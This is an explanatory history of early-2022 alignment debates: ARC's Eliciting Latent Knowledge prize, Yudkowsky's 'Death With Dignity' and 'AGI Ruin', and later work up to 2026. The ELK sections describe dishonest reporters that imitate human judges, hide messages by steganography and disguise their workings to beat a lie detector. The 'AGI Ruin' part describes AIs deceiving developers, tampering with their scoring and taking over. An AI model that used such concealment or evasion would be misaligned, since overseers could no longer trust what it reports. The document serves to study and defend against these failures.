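# The Alignment Forum, January to June 2022: the ELK Prize, "Death With Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

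## The Forum in early 2022 and ARC's prize for making an AI report what it knows

The Alignment Forum is a moderated website for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, an older and more open site. In the first half of 2022, LessWrong carried four texts, some of them shared with the Forum, that shaped the debate on whether people can make advanced AI safe. One gave the results of a prize contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had run on a single technical problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the next two, "Death With Dignity" in April and "AGI Ruin" in June. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. The fourth text was Paul Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin."

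Christiano founded ARC in 2021. It is a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, and he had previously led alignment research at OpenAI (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worried about the problem for much longer and had grown far more pessimistic about it. The two already knew where they disagreed from their long debates in the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations," where their quarrel over predictions began.

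ARC's contest shows what the more hopeful side was working on. Christiano thought that one well-chosen problem might contain much of the difficulty of alignment, and that people could work on it with pencil and paper before dangerous systems existed.

### The diamond and the camera

ARC set out the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks the reader to imagine a vault with a diamond in it. An AI runs the vault's many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow what the machinery is doing. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate samples of predicted footage, and the system then searches for actions whose predicted footage they would rate well.

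Producing footage of a safe diamond can be easier than keeping the diamond safe. Some action sequences might swap in a fake or tamper with the camera. To correctly predict footage that no longer matches the room, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. In that limited sense, it "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report such things honestly even when people can't check the answer.

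An obvious first try is to give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers could train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms and answers from that. The human simulator works out what a person who saw only the footage and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

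These two give identical answers on the training examples, which are all cases that people get right, and differ only on a theft that no viewer could spot. Both therefore have the same training loss, the error score that training reduces, so the data don't favor either one. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator, because it copies them and scores better than the honest reporter.

To make this precise, the authors suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with probabilities, joined by arrows that show which depends on which. The human's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack." The predictor's might have a separate variable for whatever occupies each point in space. Translating between these two is easy, because a program can go through the points, find the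 diamond, and look up which human value matches its coordinates. But the predictor's variables could be much stranger than coordinates, and its net could be enormous. Translation might then take any amount of computation, while the computation needed to simulate a person depends only on the person. Most of the contest's entries eventually ran into this problem.

### Builder and breaker

ARC's method was a kind of game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works inside, in which that strategy produces a dishonest reporter. The builder must then either argue that the scenario makes no sense or propose a new strategy.

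In one round of the ARC report, the builder suggests that a trusted human operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then supply the labels, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, which an observer who thinks only of 12, 90 and 17 misses. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the answer wrong and loses points, which is what the builder wanted. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more diligent observer, one who checks all hundred. This reporter does perfectly in training but still fails on any trick that no human would have thought of.

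The breaker's world can be unlikely as long as it is possible, but the failure in it must be blatant. The model must understand the question and hold the right answer internally, yet give a plainly wrong one, so borderline cases and philosophical puzzles don't count.

Christiano and colleagues held ideas to such a harsh standard because they feared that a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with too little time left to invent another. They also expected the standard to speed up research, because a simple imagined case can rule out a bad idea without an experiment. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress toward a solution, or at least toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

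### The prize

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take the role of builder and submit proposals. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win without solving the problem. It earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample already on the list, so that the breaker had to come up with a new one. It could earn $50,000 if ARC hadn't considered it before and it either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break.

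An entry still had to handle nine unfriendly features of the world that ARC listed, all at once, or prove that they could not all hold together. One was that translation could be arbitrarily complex while simulating the human took little computation. Another was that, after successful tampering, no later action might ever reveal that anything was wrong. ARC also warned that better training data alone probably wouldn't be enough. It suspected that the training penalty would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. A major purpose of the contest was to get more people to understand the problem well enough to contribute.

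The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid eight winners a total of $70,000. Sam Marks won the largest prize, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky's entries would have earned $15,000, but he couldn't receive the money because he sat on ARC's board.

The contest closed on February 15. In its final results, the Alignment Research Center reported receiving 197 proposals and awarding 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged a little under $8,000, and no entry won the $50,000.

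### How the entries broke

ARC sorted about 90 percent of the submissions into families according to the counterexample that defeated them. One family tried to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is actually going on, by favoring those whose answers vary more or shift when the predictor's internal state shifts. Suppose two worlds produce identical footage, but in one the diamond is safe and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both because its answer depends only on the footage, while the direct translator gives different answers. These proposals fail because a dishonest reporter can vary its answers at random. It can use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick some world that fits the footage, then describe that world. Its answers then change with the predictor's state but give no information about the diamond.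 ARC had already listed this trick, so the best of these entries got only honorable mentions.

Because random answers are useless to anybody, another idea is to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI had to guess the predictor's internal activations (the numbers passing through its network) from what the reporter told it. A truthful account of the room should help with that, but so would a code. A reporter can hide information in its choice of wording, or in arbitrary answers to questions that the human can't settle, and the second AI can learn to read it. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography.

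Entrants proposed stripping out the wording, allowing only short answers, and requiring answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat these fixes, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its message in the choice of an entire plausible world. Its extreme example was the far side of the moon, about which the reporter could invent anything without contradicting its other answers. A rule against irrelevant questions rules out the moon, but the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. ARC admitted that it might not be possible to send messages this way efficiently. It thought the counterexample had to assume substantially more pessimism about the world, and it paid prizes to the entries that had forced it to resort to that counterexample.

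A third family of proposals relied on continuity. A robber wants to put a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the undisturbed room. The screen goes up in 1 second on the first attempt, 0.5 on the second, 0.25 on the third, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The world is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, and so are the direct translator's answers. The human simulator reports a missing diamond nine times and then a safe one, so a penalty on sudden jumps between answers should catch it.

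It is hard to define a small change in the world. The natural measure is a small change in the predictor's activations, but that can correspond to a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, for example, inserting a single "not" barely alters the sentence but greatly changes the facts it describes. With such a predictor, the honest reporter is the one whose answers change abruptly when the activations change slightly.

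Another group of proposals tried to keep a reporter honest from the start. They would train a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, with a reporter for each, and penalize differences between successive reporters rather than the complexity of the final one. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may well be the easiest way to answer questions. After that, a small update to an honest reporter should always incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulating humans. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly believe that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because staying honest takes only small updates.

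ARC's counterexample was a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. For example, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can be predicted cell by cell or by tracking "gliders," patterns that travel across the grid, and there may be no intermediate method. A growing predictor could introduce the second method at a very low weight and rely on it more and more. An honest reporter needs a whole new translation as soon as the second method appears, however small its initial weight. If that translation is complex enough, adding a human simulator for the new part is simpler, and the resulting reporter answers honestly or not depending on how the predictor stores the fact in question.

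The entries that relied on compression did better than most. They proposed compressing the predictor's state until it held enough information to answer questions but too little to reconstruct what a person would see. The Alignment Research Center could describe a perverse form of compression that would defeat the proposal, but it conceded that this might not be computationally feasible and that the proposal did seem to make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed.

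### What people made of it

ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. They may have converged because the space of ideas is small, or only because the entrants had just read a long ARC report full of worked strategies and kept thinking along the same lines.

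After about nine months of work, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, commented under the results that he thought the problem had no simple trick solution but that ARC hadn't hit a fundamental obstruction. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at maybe one in three, and said ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until a counterexample showed why the original version was impossible.

A commenter replied that this was a mistake. Many different models fit any given set of data, so a solution also has to rely on some assumption about the model's structure, and no such assumption holds for every possible model. A standard that demands success on all of them therefore rules out the most promising answers. The objection has some force against the contest as ARC ran it, because several entries failed against predictors that nobody had shown training would produce. But nobody had ruled those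 predictors out either, and ARC had chosen its standard for exactly that situation.

While the commenter found ARC's worst case too strict, Nate Soares of MIRI thought it left out the case that would matter. In remarks that Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) reprinted in July, he argued that ELK assumes away the hard part. He expected an AI at some point to become capable across many new domains very quickly, possibly through something other than further gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train networks. The reporter would then be unable to read the AI's concepts, and a reporter that did keep up would itself be a powerful mind that needed aligning.

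### ELK since 2022

ARC did not solve the problem and has dropped most of its early approaches, as *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* acknowledges. By late 2022 it had returned to the diamond with a new plan, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Roughly, ARC hoped to understand why a model does well in ordinary cases and then flag any case where it seems to do well for a different reason, such as a hacked camera. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the plan is mostly on hold.

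ARC now works on estimating what a network will do from its weights, without relying on samples of its behavior. For simple networks with random weights, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output with less computation than sampling. The long-term goal is to estimate how often a trained model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test, and then to train the model until the estimate is low enough. Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026, with Jacob Hilton, another first-round winner, as vice president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. Xu's one-in-three estimate is for a different target, so the two figures don't show a trend.

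Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally defined the original question in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if the AI's own model of the world assigns it the highest probability, and they prove two results about training on an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable AI that results will report the evaluator's judgments rather than its own beliefs. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, the AI may still do this, provided the training method does not favor some equally capable AIs over others.

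This turns ARC's 2022 hunch about better data into a theorem, but the title overstates the result. The second result shows that avoiding the bad outcome can't be guaranteed, but not how likely that outcome is. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, the kind ARC asked for. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address the mismatch that badly weakened the contest entries.

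Researchers have since studied real models that withhold what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fit a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's sex. The most effective way to reveal the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics, but which occasionally give the true answer anyway. Several techniques made true answers more common, but none got rid of the false ones. Marks, the top winner of ARC's first round, co-wrote both papers. Unlike the owner of the diamond, the experimenters in both papers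 already knew the truth and could grade the answers against it.

Researchers have also built tools that closely resemble ARC's reporter. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests two of them: activation oracles, which are trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe those activations in prose. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporter inside the model, as a second persona with access to the same internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training data by how careful the oversight was, then asks the deployed model for the answer that an ideal overseer would approve. Contest entrants proposed much the same thing in 2022, and ARC worried that a model trained this way would learn how the labels were produced and behave badly when asked for a level of care that no real labeling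 process could achieve.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) comes closest so far to reading the predictor directly. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded their activations at each option. On questions the model was known to answer correctly, he took the activation at the right option, subtracted the average over the wrong ones, and averaged these differences into a single direction. For a new question, the method picks the option whose activation points furthest along that direction as the one the model recognizes as correct. When eight models were instructed to conceal what they knew, the method recovered the hidden answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The direction can also influence a model's answer. When Dingeto added it to a wrong option, one model chose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with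 0.5 percent for random directions.

Dingeto reports that a model trained to obscure its recognition can defeat the method's readout. Several of the counterexamples from ARC's breakers similarly involved a dishonest reporter that disguises its own workings.

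## "Death With Dignity": Yudkowsky's April post and the replies to it

On April 1, 2022, about six weeks after ARC's contest closed, Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment before somebody built an AI that could kill everyone. He set out his technical reasons two months later in "AGI Ruin." MIRI's leaders had concluded in 2020 that the research program they began in 2017 had largely failed, and they had been looking for a better plan since.

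Most of the post is about how people who believe this should carry on. Doubling a chance of survival that is close to zero leaves it close to zero, and it is hard to stay motivated by a goal one doesn't expect to reach. Yudkowsky suggested the attainable goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. As he used the word, people earn dignity by improving the odds of survival, even if everyone dies anyway, so they don't earn it by calmly accepting death or giving up.

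### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky measured dignity in log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99. The base-2 logarithm of the odds goes up by one unit, called a bit, each time the odds double.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 2:98 | 1 | 1.01 |
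| 50% to 67% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 17 | 1.00 |
| 80% to 90% | 4:1 to 9:1 | 10 | 1.17 |

The chance of survival plotted against bits is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky placed humanity far out on the flat bottom end, where even very good work barely changes that chance.

Paul Christiano commented that he disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked this measure. He imagined that Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99 percent and he himself puts it at 20 percent. Then somebody solves a problem that both consider incredibly important, such as how to translate an AI's alien picture of the world into human terms, which so many ELK entries had failed to do. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10 percent and Yudkowsky's to 98. Measured in percentage points, the reductions are ten and one, but in bits the gains are 1.17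 and 1.01. The two nearly agree on how much the work helped, and disagree mainly about how much risk there was to begin with.

Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 gives anyone 3.32 bits. Someone who thinks there are three dials would then expect to need 6.64 more bits, and someone who thinks there are ten would expect to need almost 30.

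Thomas Kwa, another commenter, gave a model in which a piece of research is worth the same number of bits to an optimist and a pessimist. In it, alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some unknown threshold *T*, and that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean *m* and spread *s*. The log odds of success (in natural logarithms) are then (*m* − *T*)/*s*, so raising the mean by a given amount adds the same number of bits wherever the threshold lies. This result depends on the shape of the curve. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the same improvement is worth more bits to someone who thinks the threshold is very far above the mean.

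Maximizing expected log odds can also lead to the wrong choice. One critic in the thread imagined a coin toss that leaves humanity with either a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance of survival. The average is 0.55 percent, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5 percent chance. But the coin toss averages −8.30 bits of log odds, against −7.64 for the guaranteed option, so someone who maximizes expected dignity would choose the lower chance of survival. Yudkowsky replied that the long-term goal is still the plain probability. He meant log odds as a short-term guide, useful while the chances are low and further opportunities are likely. Similarly, a gambler who expects many more bets stakes only part of the bankroll each time and would not stake all of it on a 51 percent chance of doubling it.

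The measure also leaves open whether a bit is worth the effort. One bit adds about a percentage point to a 1 percent chance, but only about one in a million to a one-in-a-million chance. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argued in the comments that the future at stake was so large that giving up would be an arithmetic error. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher more optimistic than Yudkowsky, disagreed. She wrote that she would not trade a large part of her present life for a tiny increase in the likelihood of a vast future, and that she might have given up the work altogether if she thought the odds were as low as Yudkowsky seemed to. Bensinger thought the chances were far too high to justify that, and said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's own figure were as low as one in a billion.

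### How to behave when losing

Yudkowsky spent much of the post warning against things people do when they are desperate, such as assuming a plan will work because everyone is dead if it doesn't. He objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If a plan needs three, each with a 10 percent chance of being true, the planner is preparing for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He expected any rescue to come as a surprise, because some part of his gloomy picture had turned out to be wrong. He thought the people best placed to use that surprise would be those who had kept an accurate view of everything else.

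Yudkowsky gave similar reasons against panic and lying. Public hysteria would lead others to associate the belief with people who can't control themselves, which would make it harder to work together if a real chance appeared. Comforting lies would also make this harder, because the people misled would not understand what suddenly needed doing and would have no reason to believe whoever had lied to them. He responded to the worry that plain speech might itself cause panic by saying that he had tried for some time not to alarm people and that it hadn't helped.

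The last warning is against breaking ordinary ethical rules to save the world. Yudkowsky thought that people who propose this count the hoped-for benefit and overlook the damage, and that such schemes don't work in real life. He applied the rule in the comments when a reader suggested mass propaganda to persuade the world to halt the supply of computer chips, which might gain a few more years. Asked about the chances of success, the reader conceded that they were low. Yudkowsky replied that the plan was therefore to do the bad thing, and that even if it worked, everybody would almost certainly die anyway. The same reader asked about making humans more intelligent. Yudkowsky said there probably wasn't time, but he favored starting because it seemed "a bit more dignified."

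Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for schemes with almost no chance of working. The reader maintained that a scheme with a real chance would justify breaking the rules, and Yudkowsky allows in the post that there might be an argument about it if the world were actually going to be saved. He answered that nobody is offered that choice in practice, but he asserted this more than he demonstrated it.

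### How much of it was a joke

The post ends with a questioner asking whether it is an April Fools' joke. The answer is "Why, of course!", followed by advice to decide by working out what is true. Several readers could not tell what Yudkowsky meant. One argued that if he really was this pessimistic, calling the post a joke was a lie, even on April 1. Yudkowsky replied that a lie has to be intended to deceive.

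Bensinger settled the matter in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed, saying that only the title and that last answer were jokes. The title was a joke because neither a high estimate of the risk nor a way of keeping up morale is a strategy. The pessimism was sincere, although the "0%" in the post was shorthand for a very small number. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity, and would become more hopeful if the situation improved.

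Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5 percent. In a survey a year earlier, he had asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Five MIRI researchers answered, with estimates of 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent, so three of them saw roughly a one in three chance of avoiding this. The question covered extinction and also futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have had. Bensinger warned that five answers might not represent the whole team.

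### The replies

AI_WAIFU, an anonymous commenter, wrote the best-known rejection, arguing that helping humanity die with dignity feels like giving up whatever the definition, that nobody will fight as hard for it as for a future they want ("I want a catgirl volcano lair not 'dignity'"), and that it will push people into gloomy inaction. AI_WAIFU proposed thinking carefully, making a plan and getting to work instead, but did not claim that the odds were better than Yudkowsky thought.

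Bensinger said he liked both the comment and the post, which guarded against different mistakes. People can lose touch with reality if they refuse to consider defeat, or lose the will to act if they dwell on it. He advised readers to try both attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

Jeffrey Ladish proposed a replacement within days, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). "Play to your outs" comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a future draw that could still save a losing player. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the losses, works out which draws could still win the game, and plays as though one of them is coming. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, with only the mood changed. When he searched for "dying with dignity," the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end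 their lives, and he thought they were a poor model for people who are supposed to keep fighting.

Critics answered that a *Magic* player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all of humanity's outs, so someone who sees only one way to win may pursue it recklessly and wreck better chances that others would have found. They also argued that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few converts of the wrong kind could outweigh many good ones. Ladish accepted the concern but thought people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He worried more that too few people were trying to make good plans, and a leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism was sapping their motivation. He admitted he didn't know of any outs himself.

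A defender of Yudkowsky's wording pointed out that, unlike Ladish's, it can help people choose between two plans that both seem to leave a 0 percent chance of survival. They may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified, and can choose it even without knowing a way to win.

Other readers argued over whether the post should have appeared. One said its popularity made them feel they were going crazy, and another said it had brought them to tears. A third expected it to cause some readers psychological harm and to make it harder to work with people outside the community. But one reader concluded from the post and the weaknesses of ARC's ELK report that nobody knew what to do, and he set aside four days that month to find out whether he could make progress on alignment himself. Another said the post had convinced him that he couldn't leave the problem to the experts. The post discouraged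 some readers and drew others to the problem, but these few volunteered reactions aren't enough to tell which effect was more common.

### MIRI turns to governments

In April 2022, one commenter argued that if alignment was as hopeless as Yudkowsky believed, even a very difficult attempt to stop AI by law would have a better chance of success. Others doubted this, noting that governments had struggled to restrict even research that makes viruses more dangerous. During 2023, MIRI adopted a view close to the commenter's. It had become even less hopeful about a technical solution, and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Those warnings included an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

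In 2024, MIRI announced that it was prioritizing policy and public communication over technical research. It conceded that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but argued that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. The April post recommends choosing between bad options in this way. One person at MIRI publicly disagreed, arguing that research was what the institute did best.

In its communications strategy for that year, MIRI set out to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime, it asked governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch", the rules and technical controls they would need to halt dangerous work later. Advisers had urged MIRI to be more diplomatic, but it refused because it expected ordinary political bargaining to produce laws too weak to matter and thought many other groups privately agreed with it but softened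 the message in public.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a *New York Times* bestseller. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. It also argues that governments can still prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and other governance researchers at MIRI, proposes a treaty to hold off such systems.

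In May 2026 MIRI (2026) still called catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. In its description of itself, MIRI writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), published in June, introduces a news and analysis channel and reports an op-ed in *The Hill* that urged the US government to lead a global halt. By October, MIRI had given away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and was circulating a memo of Chinese statements supporting international cooperation on AI.

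## "AGI Ruin": the argument of the List of Lethalities

Yudkowsky published the technical reasons for his pessimism in *AGI Ruin* on June 5, 2022. He called it a poorly organized list of rants, which he published after failing several times to write something better. Read in order, its 43 numbered points form an argument, and most of them are meant to rule out some way people might hope to survive AGI.

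The post sets a low bar for success. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that did one hugely useful job with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't require the AI to be provably safe or to share human values exactly. But he thought even a significant chance of there being any survivors was out of reach.

Yudkowsky thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, so he wasn't claiming that alignment is impossible. He compared the problem to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a function called the sigmoid inside each artificial neuron, which worked badly in networks with many layers. A much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better, but researchers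 took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expected people to build the first dangerous AI with alignment methods that, like sigmoids, are needlessly complicated and work badly.

The post also assumes two ideas. Orthogonality is the idea that a very intelligent AI can have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. A commenter complained that the list therefore never really argues that an AGI would try to kill everyone. That is a fair description, and the list has little to persuade a reader who rejects either idea.

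### One try

The argument starts from the claim that AI will surpass human ability and keep improving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. General intelligence may also bring skills that nobody trained for. As *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) points out, human brains can do astrophysics although evolution never selected them for it. Yudkowsky thought an AI far above human level could overpower humanity without much difficulty. His usual illustration was that it might design molecular machines and get unsuspecting people to help build them. He meant this as a minimum for what such an AI could do, so the argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

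Yudkowsky's "first critical try" is the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone. Engineers usually learn by failing, but if that AI is misaligned, nobody survives to fix it. He accepted that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they still have to get the dangerous one right without having seen one fail. He thought practically all of the danger came from having to get it right on the first try.

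Yudkowsky argued that declining to run such a system only delays the problem, because the chips needed to train AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. He guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Even if all the powerful actors held back, weaker ones would later gain the same ability. He allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. MIRI has since made something close to that its main goal.

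Yudkowsky argued that building only weak, harmless AI doesn't help either, because somebody else will build a strong one. He compared weak systems to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but can't prevent this. He concluded that whoever first has a powerful aligned AI must use it for a "pivotal act," a single large action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this and had chosen it because it slightly overestimates the power such an act would need.

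He then argued that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. If a weak AI could do it, people could probably do it themselves now, but they can't because their opponents are about as capable as they are. Any AI that could do it would have to think of things people can't, which would make it dangerous if it were misaligned. Developers also couldn't give it only the useful abilities, because those abilities carry over to harmful tasks, just as an AI that can drive a red car can also drive a blue one.

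### The 2026 delay

The claim that restraint only buys time had a small test in November 2026, when Anthropic, a leading developer and the maker of the Claude models, voluntarily slowed down. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," but argues that companies now need to slow down enough to steer. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage about the delay, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted it. A reader of that post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway.

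The delay may have had little effect. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

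Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model as Lifland and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

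These estimates all come from one model, and restraint by one company alone is much weaker than the kind Yudkowsky dismissed, but the estimates do fit his picture of the race. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Yudkowsky's guess of two years now looks generous, at least for today's systems. As of July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. Yudkowsky's list gives little hope that such a slowdown would last long enough.

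### Safe training and dangerous use

If somebody has to run a dangerous AI, the remaining question is whether they can align it first. Developers train a model by letting it act, grading the results and adjusting it. They can't do this with an AI that might kill them, because they might not survive to correct its mistakes. They have to train it while it is too weak, or its surroundings too limited, for it to do serious harm. Its good behavior must then carry over from these safe conditions to ones where it could take over. Such a difference between the situations an AI is trained on and those it later meets is called a distribution shift.

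It also isn't possible to practice the real task through a thousand failed attempts to destroy the world's GPUs, because other people would notice the first one.

Testing weaker models helps only with problems that those models already have. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well to fool its developers. If problems appear one after another as AI becomes more capable, and this one appears about halfway through the sequence, then about half of the problems would appear only after AIs had begun deceiving their developers. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to predict all of them and find fixes that still worked on a much stronger system.

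Some problems may not appear in any realistic form until it is too late. An AI can't seriously consider overthrowing its developers until it has a real chance of succeeding. A laboratory can set up a toy version of that situation and train the AI not to attempt a takeover, but Yudkowsky expected this to produce a patch that would fail once the AI could think in new ways. He also expected AI abilities to jump quickly, causing many safeguards to fail at about the same time.

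*Reevaluating "AGI Ruin" in 2026* disputes the size of the shift. Developers didn't need the methods they used on OpenAI's GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4, only methods that would carry over from each model to the next. A commenter replied that this works only while developers have time to update their defenses, and that each new model may be a more intelligent opponent. The outcome therefore depends largely on how large the steps between models are and whether developers can tell that the last step went well.

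### Goals that training doesn't install

The distribution shift would matter less if training reliably gave an AI the goal it was trained on. Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't, and his main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded only passing on genes, but it produced people who like sweet food and enjoy sex. In the ancestral environment, those desires helped people have children. People later invented contraception, and most feel no urge to give it up for the sake of their genes.

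Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to fail in a similar way. It selects for behavior that scores well, and many different goals can produce that behavior. Developers have no general way to install a particular goal, or to check which one they have installed.

Even an AI that cared only about its training signal would be dangerous. If people give high scores for good results, the AI can also get high scores by deceiving those people or taking control of the scoring. In the vault example from ARC's report, an AI that wants the right camera image may have no interest in the diamond. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to make an AI care about real objects rather than images of them.

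Human raters make the problem worse because their mistakes follow patterns. If they regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, an AI that learns this preference will predict their ratings better than one that always favors the right answer. The human simulator in ARC's contest had much the same advantage over the honest reporter.

### The sharp left turn

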